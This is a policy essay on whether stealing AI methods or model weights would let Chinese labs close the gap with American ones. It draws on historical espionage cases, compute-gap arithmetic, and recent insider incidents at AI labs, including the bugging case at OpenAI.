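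Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, took a more favourable view of the spying. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) quotes a letter in which he told a senior official that the spying had let the project bypass "many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". Both men may have been right, since Kurchatov was writing in 1943, when his main difficulty was deciding which lines of research to pursue, while Khariton was describing the work of building a bomb. A stolen plan can show engineers which approach works without making it much easier to carry out.

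Knowing the route saved the Soviets time. The Americans had pursued both uranium and plutonium, with two different bomb designs, because they couldn't be sure that either would work. The Soviets could concentrate on plutonium first. Some of this saving came from the Smyth Report, an official history of the American project that the US government published in August 1945, rather than from spies. The historian David Holloway believes that the stolen secrets saved the Soviets months or even years, and the Federation of American Scientists (1994) gives about two years, "according to some estimates". These are educated guesses, because nobody can test how long the Soviet project would have taken without Fuchs.

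Britain is a useful comparison because it had people as well as plans. More than twenty members of its bomb team, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. If a shortage of tacit knowledge had been the main thing slowing the Soviets, Britain should have been faster, but it took five years. However, Britain also spent far less on the project, and other parts of its government were reluctant to release skilled staff. In both countries, much of the effort went into making the plutonium, which a bomb design doesn't provide, just as a training method doesn't provide chips. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that we can't tell from the dates how long the design work alone would have taken.

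Pakistan and Iraq provide somewhat better evidence that plans and equipment are not enough. American officials said that China had given Pakistan the design of a warhead it had successfully tested in 1966, and that the Pakistanis still needed several years to master it. One official said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Iraq bought specialised furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies and thoroughly searched the published literature. After some fifteen years it still had no bomb, partly because Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981 and partly because it was short of skilled people.

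Dennis also cites the Livermore laboratory in California, whose first two test bombs failed in 1953 even though it had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. I find that example hard to use, because Livermore had chosen a new kind of design.

The spread of the hydrogen bomb better shows what happens when the recipient already has experience. Four countries followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, and three of them made the step faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge may matter most for a country's first bomb, because by the time it attempts the next kind, it has a trained team.

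### Why fighter jets are harder to copy than battleships

*Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), by the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, argues that military technology has become so much more complex that imitation is now harder than it used to be, despite globalisation and cyber espionage. Many scholars of international relations have assumed that a country that starts behind can catch up cheaply because others have already paid for the research, but the paper disputes this for modern weapons. It compares Germany's attempt to match the British navy before the First World War with China's attempts to match American stealth fighters. Germany had its own version of the *Dreadnought*, Britain's new type of battleship, in service within about three years.

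A modern fighter has many parts that affect one another, and a small fault in one can bring down the aircraft. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), Gilli and Gilli note that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure would be too high for a single-engine fighter. At the time, China was behind in both jet engines and aerospace software. In War on the Rocks, they quote former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

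Another article in The Diplomat, *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), objects that laws may explain part of China's lag. If advanced weapons were so hard to copy, governments would have less need for export controls and intellectual property law to keep the technology from spreading. A country that can't buy the right parts will copy slowly even if it understands the design well. Similarly, a Chinese lab that failed to exploit a stolen AI method might lack the skill to use it, or simply the chips.

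The argument from complexity also applies less well to AI models than to aircraft. A jet engine has to work on every flight. If a training run goes wrong, engineers lose some time and money, but they can go back to a saved copy of the model and try again. A model that comes out slightly worse than the original may also still be very useful. Advanced chips and the machines that make them are much more like jet engines.

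### What East Germany gained from its informants

East German espionage is easier to measure because the Stasi, the country's security ministry, kept a database of the scientific and technical information its informants in the West sent back. The database covers 1968 to 1989 and contains 189,725 items from nearly 3,000 informants. Some informants answered specific requests from industry. In November 1986, for example, the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and in 1988 informants delivered a chip and information on how to make such circuits.

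Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used this database to estimate the spying's effect on East German productivity. Stasi staff had tagged each item with keywords, so the two economists could match items to industries. For each industry in East and West Germany, they calculated total factor productivity, a measure of how much it produced with a given amount of labour and equipment. They then tested whether East German industries that received more stolen information had faster productivity growth over the following years, relative to the same industries in West Germany.

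The economists estimate that without the spying, East German productivity as a share of West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. In Glitz and Meyersson (2017), an earlier version of the study, East German productivity in 1989 was about 35 percent of the West German level, and taking 13.3 percent off that leaves about 30 percent. So two decades of industrial espionage gained East Germany about five percentage points and left it 65 points behind. The earlier version also put the loss without spying at only about 6 percent, so the figure depends a good deal on the method.

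East Germany stole a great deal of information about electronics but still fell further behind, because Western companies were advancing faster than it could copy them. About two-thirds of the stolen items that the economists could match to an industry concerned computers and electronics. West German productivity in that industry was 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. By the 2017 estimate, it would have reached 6.6 times without the spying.

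The spying helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level. In those industries, the same amount of stolen information, relative to output, had about three times the effect it had in the next closest group. The economists found no clear effect in the industries furthest behind. They think the more advanced industries benefited more because they had engineers who could use the information, an ability called absorptive capacity.

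Most of the benefit came from a small number of items. From 1980 the Stasi graded much of what it received, and only 2.8 percent of the graded items earned the top mark, "very valuable". These had by far the largest effect on productivity, while items graded average, about two-thirds of the total, had no detectable effect. Items with low marks did seem to help, though, so the grades can't have been very reliable. But industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, which suggests that spying partly replaced their own research.

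The economists checked whether the Stasi had simply sent informants into industries that were about to catch up anyway. They looked at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting, assuming that many had retired or lost their jobs. The estimated benefit of spying was, if anything, larger. They also tested 18 other countries that were outside the communist bloc and not supplied by the Stasi, and found no similar pattern overall.

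A Western trade embargo and a closed border cut East Germany off from most lawful means of learning about new technology. Chinese AI researchers today can read American papers and attend conferences, and many have studied or worked in the United States. Because they can learn so much lawfully, spying is likely to add less for China than it did for East Germany.

### What this means for AI

Computer files lose much less in copying than bomb designs did. The British bomb team knew how explosive charges should fit together but never found a way to stop them shrinking unevenly in their moulds, and had to fill the gaps with adhesive tape. A stolen training program runs the same instructions on the thief's computers as on the owner's, and should do much the same thing if the computers are similar. A finding that can be stated in one sentence also loses nothing when it is passed on.

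CAISI's test of a downloaded Chinese model suggests that model weights take the least unwritten skill of all to use. They are a finished product, so stealing them is more like stealing a bomb than its blueprint.

Training a new frontier model is more like the work at Los Alamos. Thousands of chips have to run together for weeks, and some of them fail. If the model's error rate suddenly jumps, someone has to decide whether the cause is bad data, a software fault or a setting that worked in small trials but fails at full scale. Engineers who have seen this before usually find the cause sooner. Researchers also have to choose which few of their many ideas are worth an expensive test, and they often can't fully explain their choices.

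Stolen software may also be of little use on a different system. A company whose chips differed from Google's, for example, would need skilled engineers to rewrite much of the code that Ding took.

Chinese labs have such engineers. They have trained models that trail the best American ones by months, so they are much more like the East German industries that were close to the West German level than like Iraq's bomb programme. A good stolen method would probably be useful to them. But a lab that can use a method quickly may also be able to discover it before long, so the theft might save it less time than its ability to use stolen methods suggests. The time saved also depends on the lab's supply of chips.

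The East German grades are also a reason not to judge a theft by its size. A competitor might have learned more from one message explaining why a lab had changed its training method than from all of Ding's documents.

### AI agents and what companies write down

The amount of knowledge that people leave unwritten changes over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the method into machines that laboratories can now buy and train their staff to use. Something similar has happened in AI, where free software now does many jobs that used to require a specialist.

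AI agents, models that use tools such as a code editor to carry out multi-step tasks, may speed this up. Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made this case to a congressional commission in April 2026. He points out that agents work best with plenty of information, so companies are putting their working knowledge into a form that computers can read (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). His example is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. The machine is hard to build even with stolen designs, and keeping it running takes decades of experience that engineers carry in their heads. As companies write down more of this knowledge for their agents, hackers can steal more of it.

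Lohn gives no data on how much companies have written down so far, and there must be limits to what they can. Nobody can write instructions for a skill they can't describe, and running a lithography machine takes some skill in handling physical parts. His argument seems stronger for AI labs, where nearly all the work happens on computers. For example, an engineer might once have recognised a certain kind of failed training run from experience. If she now has an agent watch the runs overnight, she has to tell it what to look for and what to do. Her notes, and the agent's record of what it tried and whether it worked, are files that someone can copy.

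The thief could also give those notes to its own AI agent, which would reduce its need for experienced staff. PCR machines did the same for laboratories, but Iraq's experience is a reason to doubt that bought tools can replace such staff entirely. Some judgement will probably remain unwritten for a while, and a rival can get it only by hiring people who have it, including Chinese researchers who return home.

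Writing more down may also make some thefts easier to prove, since an employer may have a record of who downloaded an agent's instructions.

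## Would stolen engineering secrets close the gap?

Chinese AI labs have the engineers to use stolen methods, but how much they would gain also depends on how many chips they have and how soon American labs move on to better methods. Rough estimates are possible for all of this, and some come from the people who warn most strongly about espionage.

### The claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the claim in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that stealing the American labs' algorithmic secrets would help China as much as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger. He thought that if the labs kept their secrets, their advantage could be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times the compute. By comparison, he guessed that US export controls on chips made compute about three times as expensive for Chinese labs.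 He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved.

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding, though he didn't describe a particular theft.

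In *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects China to steal finished models as well as methods. He thinks American labs won't have good enough security to protect AI that can replace human experts if it arrives soon. He expects the United States would also steal from China if a Chinese company were ahead and kept its models closed. Such theft would leave the two sides roughly equal, "except in their available compute" and perhaps in how well they used their AI systems.

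For stolen methods to close the gap, four things have to be true:

1. The secrets are worth a lot of compute.
2. Someone can carry them away in a usable form.
3. The recipient has the chips to use them.
4. They stay valuable long enough to matter.

Greenblatt's exception for compute means that he doesn't take the chips for granted, so his "roughly equal" is a weaker claim than it sounds.

### Turning compute into months

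Effective compute is chips times the efficiency of the methods, so it measures gains from chips and from methods on one scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that if a better method halves the compute a lab needs for a given level of capability, the lab can work as if it had twice as many chips.

Suppose the leading lab has R times as much effective compute as the follower, and the leader's effective compute grows g-fold each year. At some point in the past, the leader had only as much as the follower has now. The gap is the number of months since then. In m months the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g^(m/12), so the gap is the value of m that makes this factor equal to R:

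gap in months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes that growth is steady and that labs with equal effective compute make equally good models.

In an illustrative case, an American lab has 8 times as many chips as a Chinese lab and its methods are twice as efficient, so R is 16. Its compute grows fourfold a year and its methods improve threefold, so g is 12. The gap is then 13.4 months. If the Chinese lab steals every method the American lab has, R falls to 8 and the gap to 10.0 months. If it instead acquires as many chips as the American lab but steals no methods, the gap falls to 3.3 months.

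The theft saves only about three months because copying can at best make the Chinese lab's methods as good as the American lab's. To make up for having an eighth of the chips, the Chinese lab would need methods eight times as efficient, and the American lab has no such methods to steal. The Chinese lab's methods might become slightly better than any one American lab's if it stole from several and combined the best of each.

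### How much compute the secrets are worth

Aschenbrenner assumed that methods improve about threefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes about 25 months to build, and a hundredfold advantage takes more than four years. His figures therefore depend on American labs being years ahead in their methods, as he expected they would be if they kept their secrets. If methods improve faster, a shorter lead gives the same advantage.

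Nobody knows very well how quickly AI is becoming more efficient, because outsiders often have to estimate how much compute went into a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured how quickly the price of reaching a given test score fell among open models and, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, found an improvement of about threefold a year. Amodei estimates that the cost of a given level of intelligence falls fourfold a year. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes better data and post-training as well as better algorithms, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

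The rate also includes published methods, so only part of the progress it measures comes from secrets a Chinese lab could steal. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, made training far more efficient, but Google published it in 2017.

#### Do bigger labs gain more from the same idea?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, changing one component at a time, to find where past gains came from. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same score. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold. Someone who steals ten techniques therefore can't expect their gains to multiply.

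The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. They extended the trend to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated that the change from LSTMs to early transformers produced a 352-fold gain. A later correction to the balance between model size and training data added another 3.7-fold gain. The total gain from 2012 to 2023 was about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and these two changes accounted for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

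If the gains from new secrets grow with compute, as the transformer's did, the secrets are worth less to a lab with fewer chips. In the version of the results that Epoch AI describes, the transformer's gain rose from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. On that trend, the gain shrinks by a factor of about 2.6 when compute falls by a factor of ten. A method that gave an American lab a tenfold gain would give a Chinese lab with a tenth of the compute less than a fourfold gain.

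This assumption is very uncertain. The later improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave about the same gain at every model size tested. Their largest models had 29 million parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion, and Epoch AI objects that the conclusions depend on extending a trend about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The study also leaves out post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened.

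A secret can also be more valuable to a small lab if the idea works only at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes some advances as compute-dependent: they give little benefit in small experiments, or even do harm, and pay off only with a lot of compute. A lab with few chips could test such an idea, see no improvement and drop it. A spy's report that the idea works at full scale would save the lab an experiment it might not have enough chips to run. The formula doesn't count this saving, which could be large, since AI companies use more compute on experiments than on the final training of their models.

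#### Better data and single breakthroughs

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, compared with 3.7 times for better recipes. A spy who brought back a model's design without the data, or the method for filtering it, could therefore miss most of the benefit. However, Patel and Han think that data quality may matter less for large models, and that many recipe improvements were useful mainly because they made larger training runs possible.

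The best support for Aschenbrenner's tenfold figure comes from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to them was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although they cost more to run. One breakthrough can therefore match a tenfold increase in chips, at least for a while. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and several other labs had their own within months.

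Amodei's figure of $100 million for a secret is small compared with what Anthropic now spends on compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. A secret worth $100 million would have equalled almost a quarter of the 2023 bill, but it equals only a quarter of one percent of spending at the later rate. A hundred such secrets, if their values added up, would be worth about three months of that spending. However, a method that saves a fixed percentage of compute becomes more valuable as spending rises, and Amodei may also have had some much more valuable secrets in mind.

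### Can a thief carry them away?

Some of the secrets are easy to pass on. Aschenbrenner compares them to the strategies of trading firms, where people told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage. He also heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs.

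A large collection of training data is harder to smuggle out than an idea, and some engineering judgement is tacit, so a thief can't copy it. Most thefts would therefore fall short of the full parity in methods in the illustrative example. Trading firms keep their secrets, and Aschenbrenner thinks AI labs could too, since perhaps only a few dozen people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough.

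American labs can also read the methods that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that this reduces the relative benefit of copying. If both sides adopt the same improvement, a tenfold difference in compute remains.

### Does China have the chips?

Researchers often measure chip stocks in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. China's total would then be about 2 million. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* similarly estimates that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire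 Chinese AI industry.

Chinese factories can't make up the difference soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese chips also come with buggy and poorly documented software, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains.

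Prominent Chinese researchers share some of this pessimism. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that speakers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups at a Beijing conference saw a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years.

#### The AI Futures Project's argument that compute decides

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, China steals both algorithmic secrets and model weights but stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028. Some readers thought this underestimated China. The group replied that compute would decide the outcome. It estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and expected those shares to stay about the same through 2027.

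The group gives two main reasons why better methods wouldn't make up for the missing chips. First, methods constantly leak between companies through papers, the behaviour of released models, researchers who change jobs and spying, so no country is likely to build up a big lead in them. Second, researchers need compute to test their ideas. When the group modelled AI systems increasing the number of top-level researchers a thousandfold with the same supply of chips, progress became only about 25 times as fast. That result depends on the group's own assumptions and hasn't been observed, but the basic point seems sound, because researchers with no chips can't find out which ideas work.

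The strongest objection to this argument is that a country's total compute matters less than how much one lab can use. The AI Futures Project accepts this, which is why its scenario has China only a few months behind. It expected China to start pooling its chips in 2026, until a single national project had 10% of the world's compute, compared with 15–20% for the leading American company. That would cut the American lead in chips from fivefold to between 1.5-fold and twofold. With g at 12, the gap would be two to three months if methods are equal.

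CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* makes a similar case for pooling. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million by the end of 2025, but argued that China could still build clusters of about 100,000 chips, matching the largest American ones of the time. Pooling would stop working once a single frontier model required millions of chips, which CSIS thought could happen by 2030.

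The United States could also sell China more chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. In the formula, doubling a lab's chips saves as many months as copying a method twice as efficient. A large change in export policy could therefore narrow the gap more than most thefts would.

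### The gap with figures for 2025 and 2026

The 2025 figures in the table come from applying the same formula to published estimates. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States has five times as many chips as China, and Amodei said in his talk that spending on training was rising about tenfold a year and that methods were improving fourfold.

The chip figure for 2026 comes from Epoch AI, which found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year by November 2026. The three rows use Epoch AI's low, middle and high figures for improvement in methods. No one outside the labs can measure how much better American methods are, so the table's figure of twice as efficient remains an illustrative assumption.

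| Inputs | American advantage in chips | Yearly growth (compute × methods) | Gap before theft | Gap after copying every method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 8 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 13.4 months | 10.0 months |
| 2025 | 5 | 10 × 4 = 40 | 7.5 months | 5.2 months |
| 2026, slow methods | 10 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 17.3 months | 13.3 months |
| 2026, best guess | 10 | 4 × 10 = 40 | 9.7 months | 7.5 months |
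| 2026, fast methods | 10 | 4 × 50 = 200 | 6.8 months | 5.2 months |

Copying every method saves between one and a half and four months, but most of the gap remains in every row. The gap is shorter when progress is faster, because the leader needed less time to build the same advantage.

The result depends heavily on how much better the American methods are. If they were ten times as efficient, as Aschenbrenner suggested they might become, the gap in the best-guess row would be 15 months, and theft would halve it. But most measurements for late 2026 show a much shorter gap, so either American labs never had such a large advantage in methods, or Chinese labs have already made up much of it.

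Saving two or three months could still matter. Aschenbrenner, whose concern is partly about safety, argues that a lead of one to two years would give the United States time to make extremely powerful AI systems safe before a competitor caught up, while a lead of one to two months would not. If he is right, a theft could do a lot of harm without closing the gap.

### Why the measured gap is smaller

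A gap of four to eight months seemed a reasonable estimate for late 2026, but the best-guess calculation gives nearly ten months. At the same growth rate, the American lab would have 3.4 times as much effective compute with a four-month gap and 11.7 times as much with an eight-month gap. The lower figure is well below the tenfold difference in chips.

One explanation is that the tenfold figure exaggerates the difference in training compute. It compares total spending, which includes compute used to serve customers and run experiments. It also leaves out the largest Chinese technology companies, such as Alibaba, and any one American lab can use much less compute than the national total. Epoch AI notes that the gap in compute used to train individual models has grown, though not dramatically.

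Another is that following takes less compute than leading. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found that the least compute any model had used to reach a given level of capability fell about 60-fold a year. That may be too high. One commenter on LessWrong called it an overestimate, but also thought the usual figure of threefold was too low. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, probably explains part of the fall. Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation could narrow a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several. If that factor were three, and methods were otherwise equal, the formula would give a gap of 3.9 months. That is close to the four months Epoch AI measured for the best open-weight models in 2026, but the match is partly luck, because "several" could mean two or five.

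The real gap may also be larger than the measured one. Public tests overstate Chinese models' abilities, and outsiders can't test American labs' internal models. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Nathan Lambert judges that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind the best closed ones. A gap that large would leave much less to explain about how Chinese labs stay so close.

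Chinese labs may already be stealing American methods, though this is very hard to check. If they are, the measured gap already includes the benefit. Aschenbrenner's essay quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was getting nightly downloads of all American AI research and code. If that were true, more theft of methods could hardly narrow the gap, and better security might widen it. If Chinese labs have kept up by other means, a successful theft could still help them. The size of the gap can't settle which is right, because China would stay a few months behind in either case.

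### One theft or continuing access

A single theft loses its value as the victim improves its methods. If methods improve threefold a year, the victim regains a twofold advantage in 7.6 months. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, this takes 3.6 months, and at Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 2.1-fold, about 11.

These figures assume that, after the theft, the thief learns of new methods with the same delay as before. Suppose a Chinese lab normally learns of an American method 7.6 months after its invention, perhaps from a paper or a new employee. After stealing everything at once, it would learn nothing new from those sources for 7.6 months, and the old gap would return. A lab that built its own inventions on the stolen methods would keep some of its gain for longer.

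The lab would also need time to train a model with what it had stolen. Epoch AI uses three months as an example, during which the American lab would continue to improve. The old gap would return after 7.6 months, so a three-month training run would use up much of the benefit.

Continuing access is more valuable than a single theft. A spy who stayed inside the lab, or a hacker who could keep returning, could pass on each method as the lab adopted it. The thief could then start training at about the same time as the victim, without waiting for a release. In the illustrative example, the thief's gap would stay at about 10 months instead of gradually returning to 13.4. It would not shrink further, because the thief would still have an eighth as many chips as the victim.

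Some secrets stay useful for longer than a few months. The transformer has lasted nine years, and a breakthrough of that size would help a thief for much longer than a slightly better training setting. Gundlach and colleagues found that such breakthroughs have produced most of the gains in pre-training efficiency. But they are hard to keep secret for long, because other labs notice when a competitor's models suddenly improve.

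### Stolen weights

Stealing model weights has a different effect because the thief doesn't need to train anything. In the illustrative example, the Chinese lab's own models would take 13.4 months to match the American lab's newest model. The stolen copy would be the Chinese lab's best model during that time, though it would gradually fall behind the American lab's newer ones. One theft of weights would therefore gain the Chinese lab more time than one theft of methods.

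With an eighth of the chips, the thief could run only about an eighth as many copies of the model. That might be enough for some military or intelligence work, but not for selling the model to hundreds of millions of people.

The number of copies matters more once AI systems do much of the research on their successors. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4's weights would have been of little use to China. He most feared that China would steal a model able to do AI research by itself, just before such models began to sharply speed up progress. China could then use the model to improve its own methods and work out the algorithmic secrets it had failed to steal, and the American lead could vanish.

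Greenblatt also expects China to steal models of this kind, but he thinks compute would then be the most important remaining difference between the two countries. A lab with fewer chips would run fewer AI researchers and give each one fewer experiments. He therefore wants export controls to cover the chips that run models as well as those that train them.

A thief with lasting access to a lab's servers could copy each new model when the lab finished it. The thief's best model would then never be far behind the lab's, however few chips the thief had. Of the ways theft could close the gap, this one depends least on how many chips China has and most on the labs' security.

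## Insiders, and how well the leading labs are protected

A thief who wanted every new model as soon as a lab finished it would need access that lasted for months. Hackers sometimes manage that, but a spy agency may find it easier to use an insider, a person such as an employee or contractor who has authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or plans. Insiders are already past many of the defences that keep strangers out, and they can explain what a stolen document means.

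### Volunteers, recruits, coerced staff and placed agents

A volunteer offers secrets before anyone asks, often for money or out of resentment. A recruit agrees to help after someone approaches them. A coerced employee gives in to threats, perhaps against relatives. A placed agent is already working for someone else when applying for the job. Careful checks on applicants may catch a placed agent, but employers can't use them to predict whether an honest new engineer will agree to sell secrets years later.

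Of the defendants in AI cases that have reached court, Linwei Ding comes closest to being a volunteer. He copied Google's files while planning his own business, and his trial produced no evidence that the Chinese government had prompted him to do it.

Recruitment by a state is better documented in aviation than in AI. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, invited a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk at a university in China, then began asking for technical information about jet engines. The engineer cooperated with the FBI, the Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018, and an American jury convicted him in 2021. In *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, said that an approach to an executive may begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, and rarely begins with a request for secrets.

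The evidence for coercion at AI labs consists mostly of warnings. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, have argued that the Chinese government can pressure Chinese citizens at American labs, including through their families at home. The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence* is a long interview with them about espionage and lab security. Much of Gladstone's evidence comes from interviews with people it doesn't name, so outsiders can't check how often such pressure happens or whether it has ever led anyone to reveal a secret.

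People in the United States have been pressured through relatives from China. In 2023 a jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a campaign to make a former Chinese official living in New Jersey return to China. The organisers had flown his elderly father over from China to persuade him. But the Chinese government wanted him back as a fugitive, and nobody was trying to get his employer's files. An engineer under similar pressure might also report it to the company or the FBI, and would be more likely to do so if the company treated people who report threats as victims instead of taking away their access.

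When Anthropic filed papers to sell shares to the public in late 2026, it warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on its staff after they join, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). It also wrote that it had already been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". The warning about pressure is weak evidence, because companies list many possible risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The second statement describes something that had happened, but it doesn't identify the applicants or indicate whether any of them got a job. North Korea has placed many remote IT workers in American companies under false names, mainly to earn wages for the state, so a false identity need not point to China or to an interest in AI secrets.

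The public record therefore contains little about any kind of insider. That would be true whether the labs had few spies or many who were good at avoiding detection.

### The breach and the recording device at OpenAI

Public accounts attribute the 2023 breach at OpenAI to an outsider. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that a hacker compromised the company's internal messaging system, exposing private information about its technology. The New York Times, which first reported the breach in July 2024, wrote that the hacker read discussions in an online forum where employees talked about their work, but did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It didn't tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and it didn't tell the FBI because executives believed the hacker was a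 private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI at the time, then sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China from stealing its secrets.

The October 2026 case does involve an alleged insider. On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the criminal complaint, as described in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), somebody had hidden the device in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. Its contents were encrypted. Meetings in the room often dealt with unpublished research, product plans and the company's work with governments.

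On 9 October the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Security cameras had recorded him near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there. Prosecutors also have footage from 5 October that, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, shows him planting a recording device. OpenAI had already found the first one.

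Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. To prove this, they don't have to identify a trade secret or show that he meant to benefit a foreign government. The espionage case against Ding failed on that last point.

The foreign government that prosecutors have mentioned is Saudi Arabia's, not China's. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarises WIRED's reporting, reports prosecutors' claim that a member of the Saudi royal family was recruiting Alfozan for a job on a planned AI initiative there. The two were often in touch during 2025 and 2026. Alfozan had also booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for a few days after his arrest, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). Prosecutors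 raised these contacts to argue that he might flee before trial, and a job offer does not by itself show that he was told to spy.

Alfozan's lawyers told the court in November that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that this assumed, without support, that their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). On 24 November a magistrate judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. Prosecutors asked the court the next day to send him back to jail, and it set a hearing for 3 December. No jury has heard the case, so the claims about what he did and for whom remain allegations.

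Some former employees weren't surprised that someone had planted a device. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. These employees argued that the company's controls were lax enough for outsiders, including foreign governments, to obtain sensitive information about its technology. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI has since begun to change its approach. The similarity of the five accounts makes them more persuasive, though former employees may remember their own warnings more favorably than their managers would.

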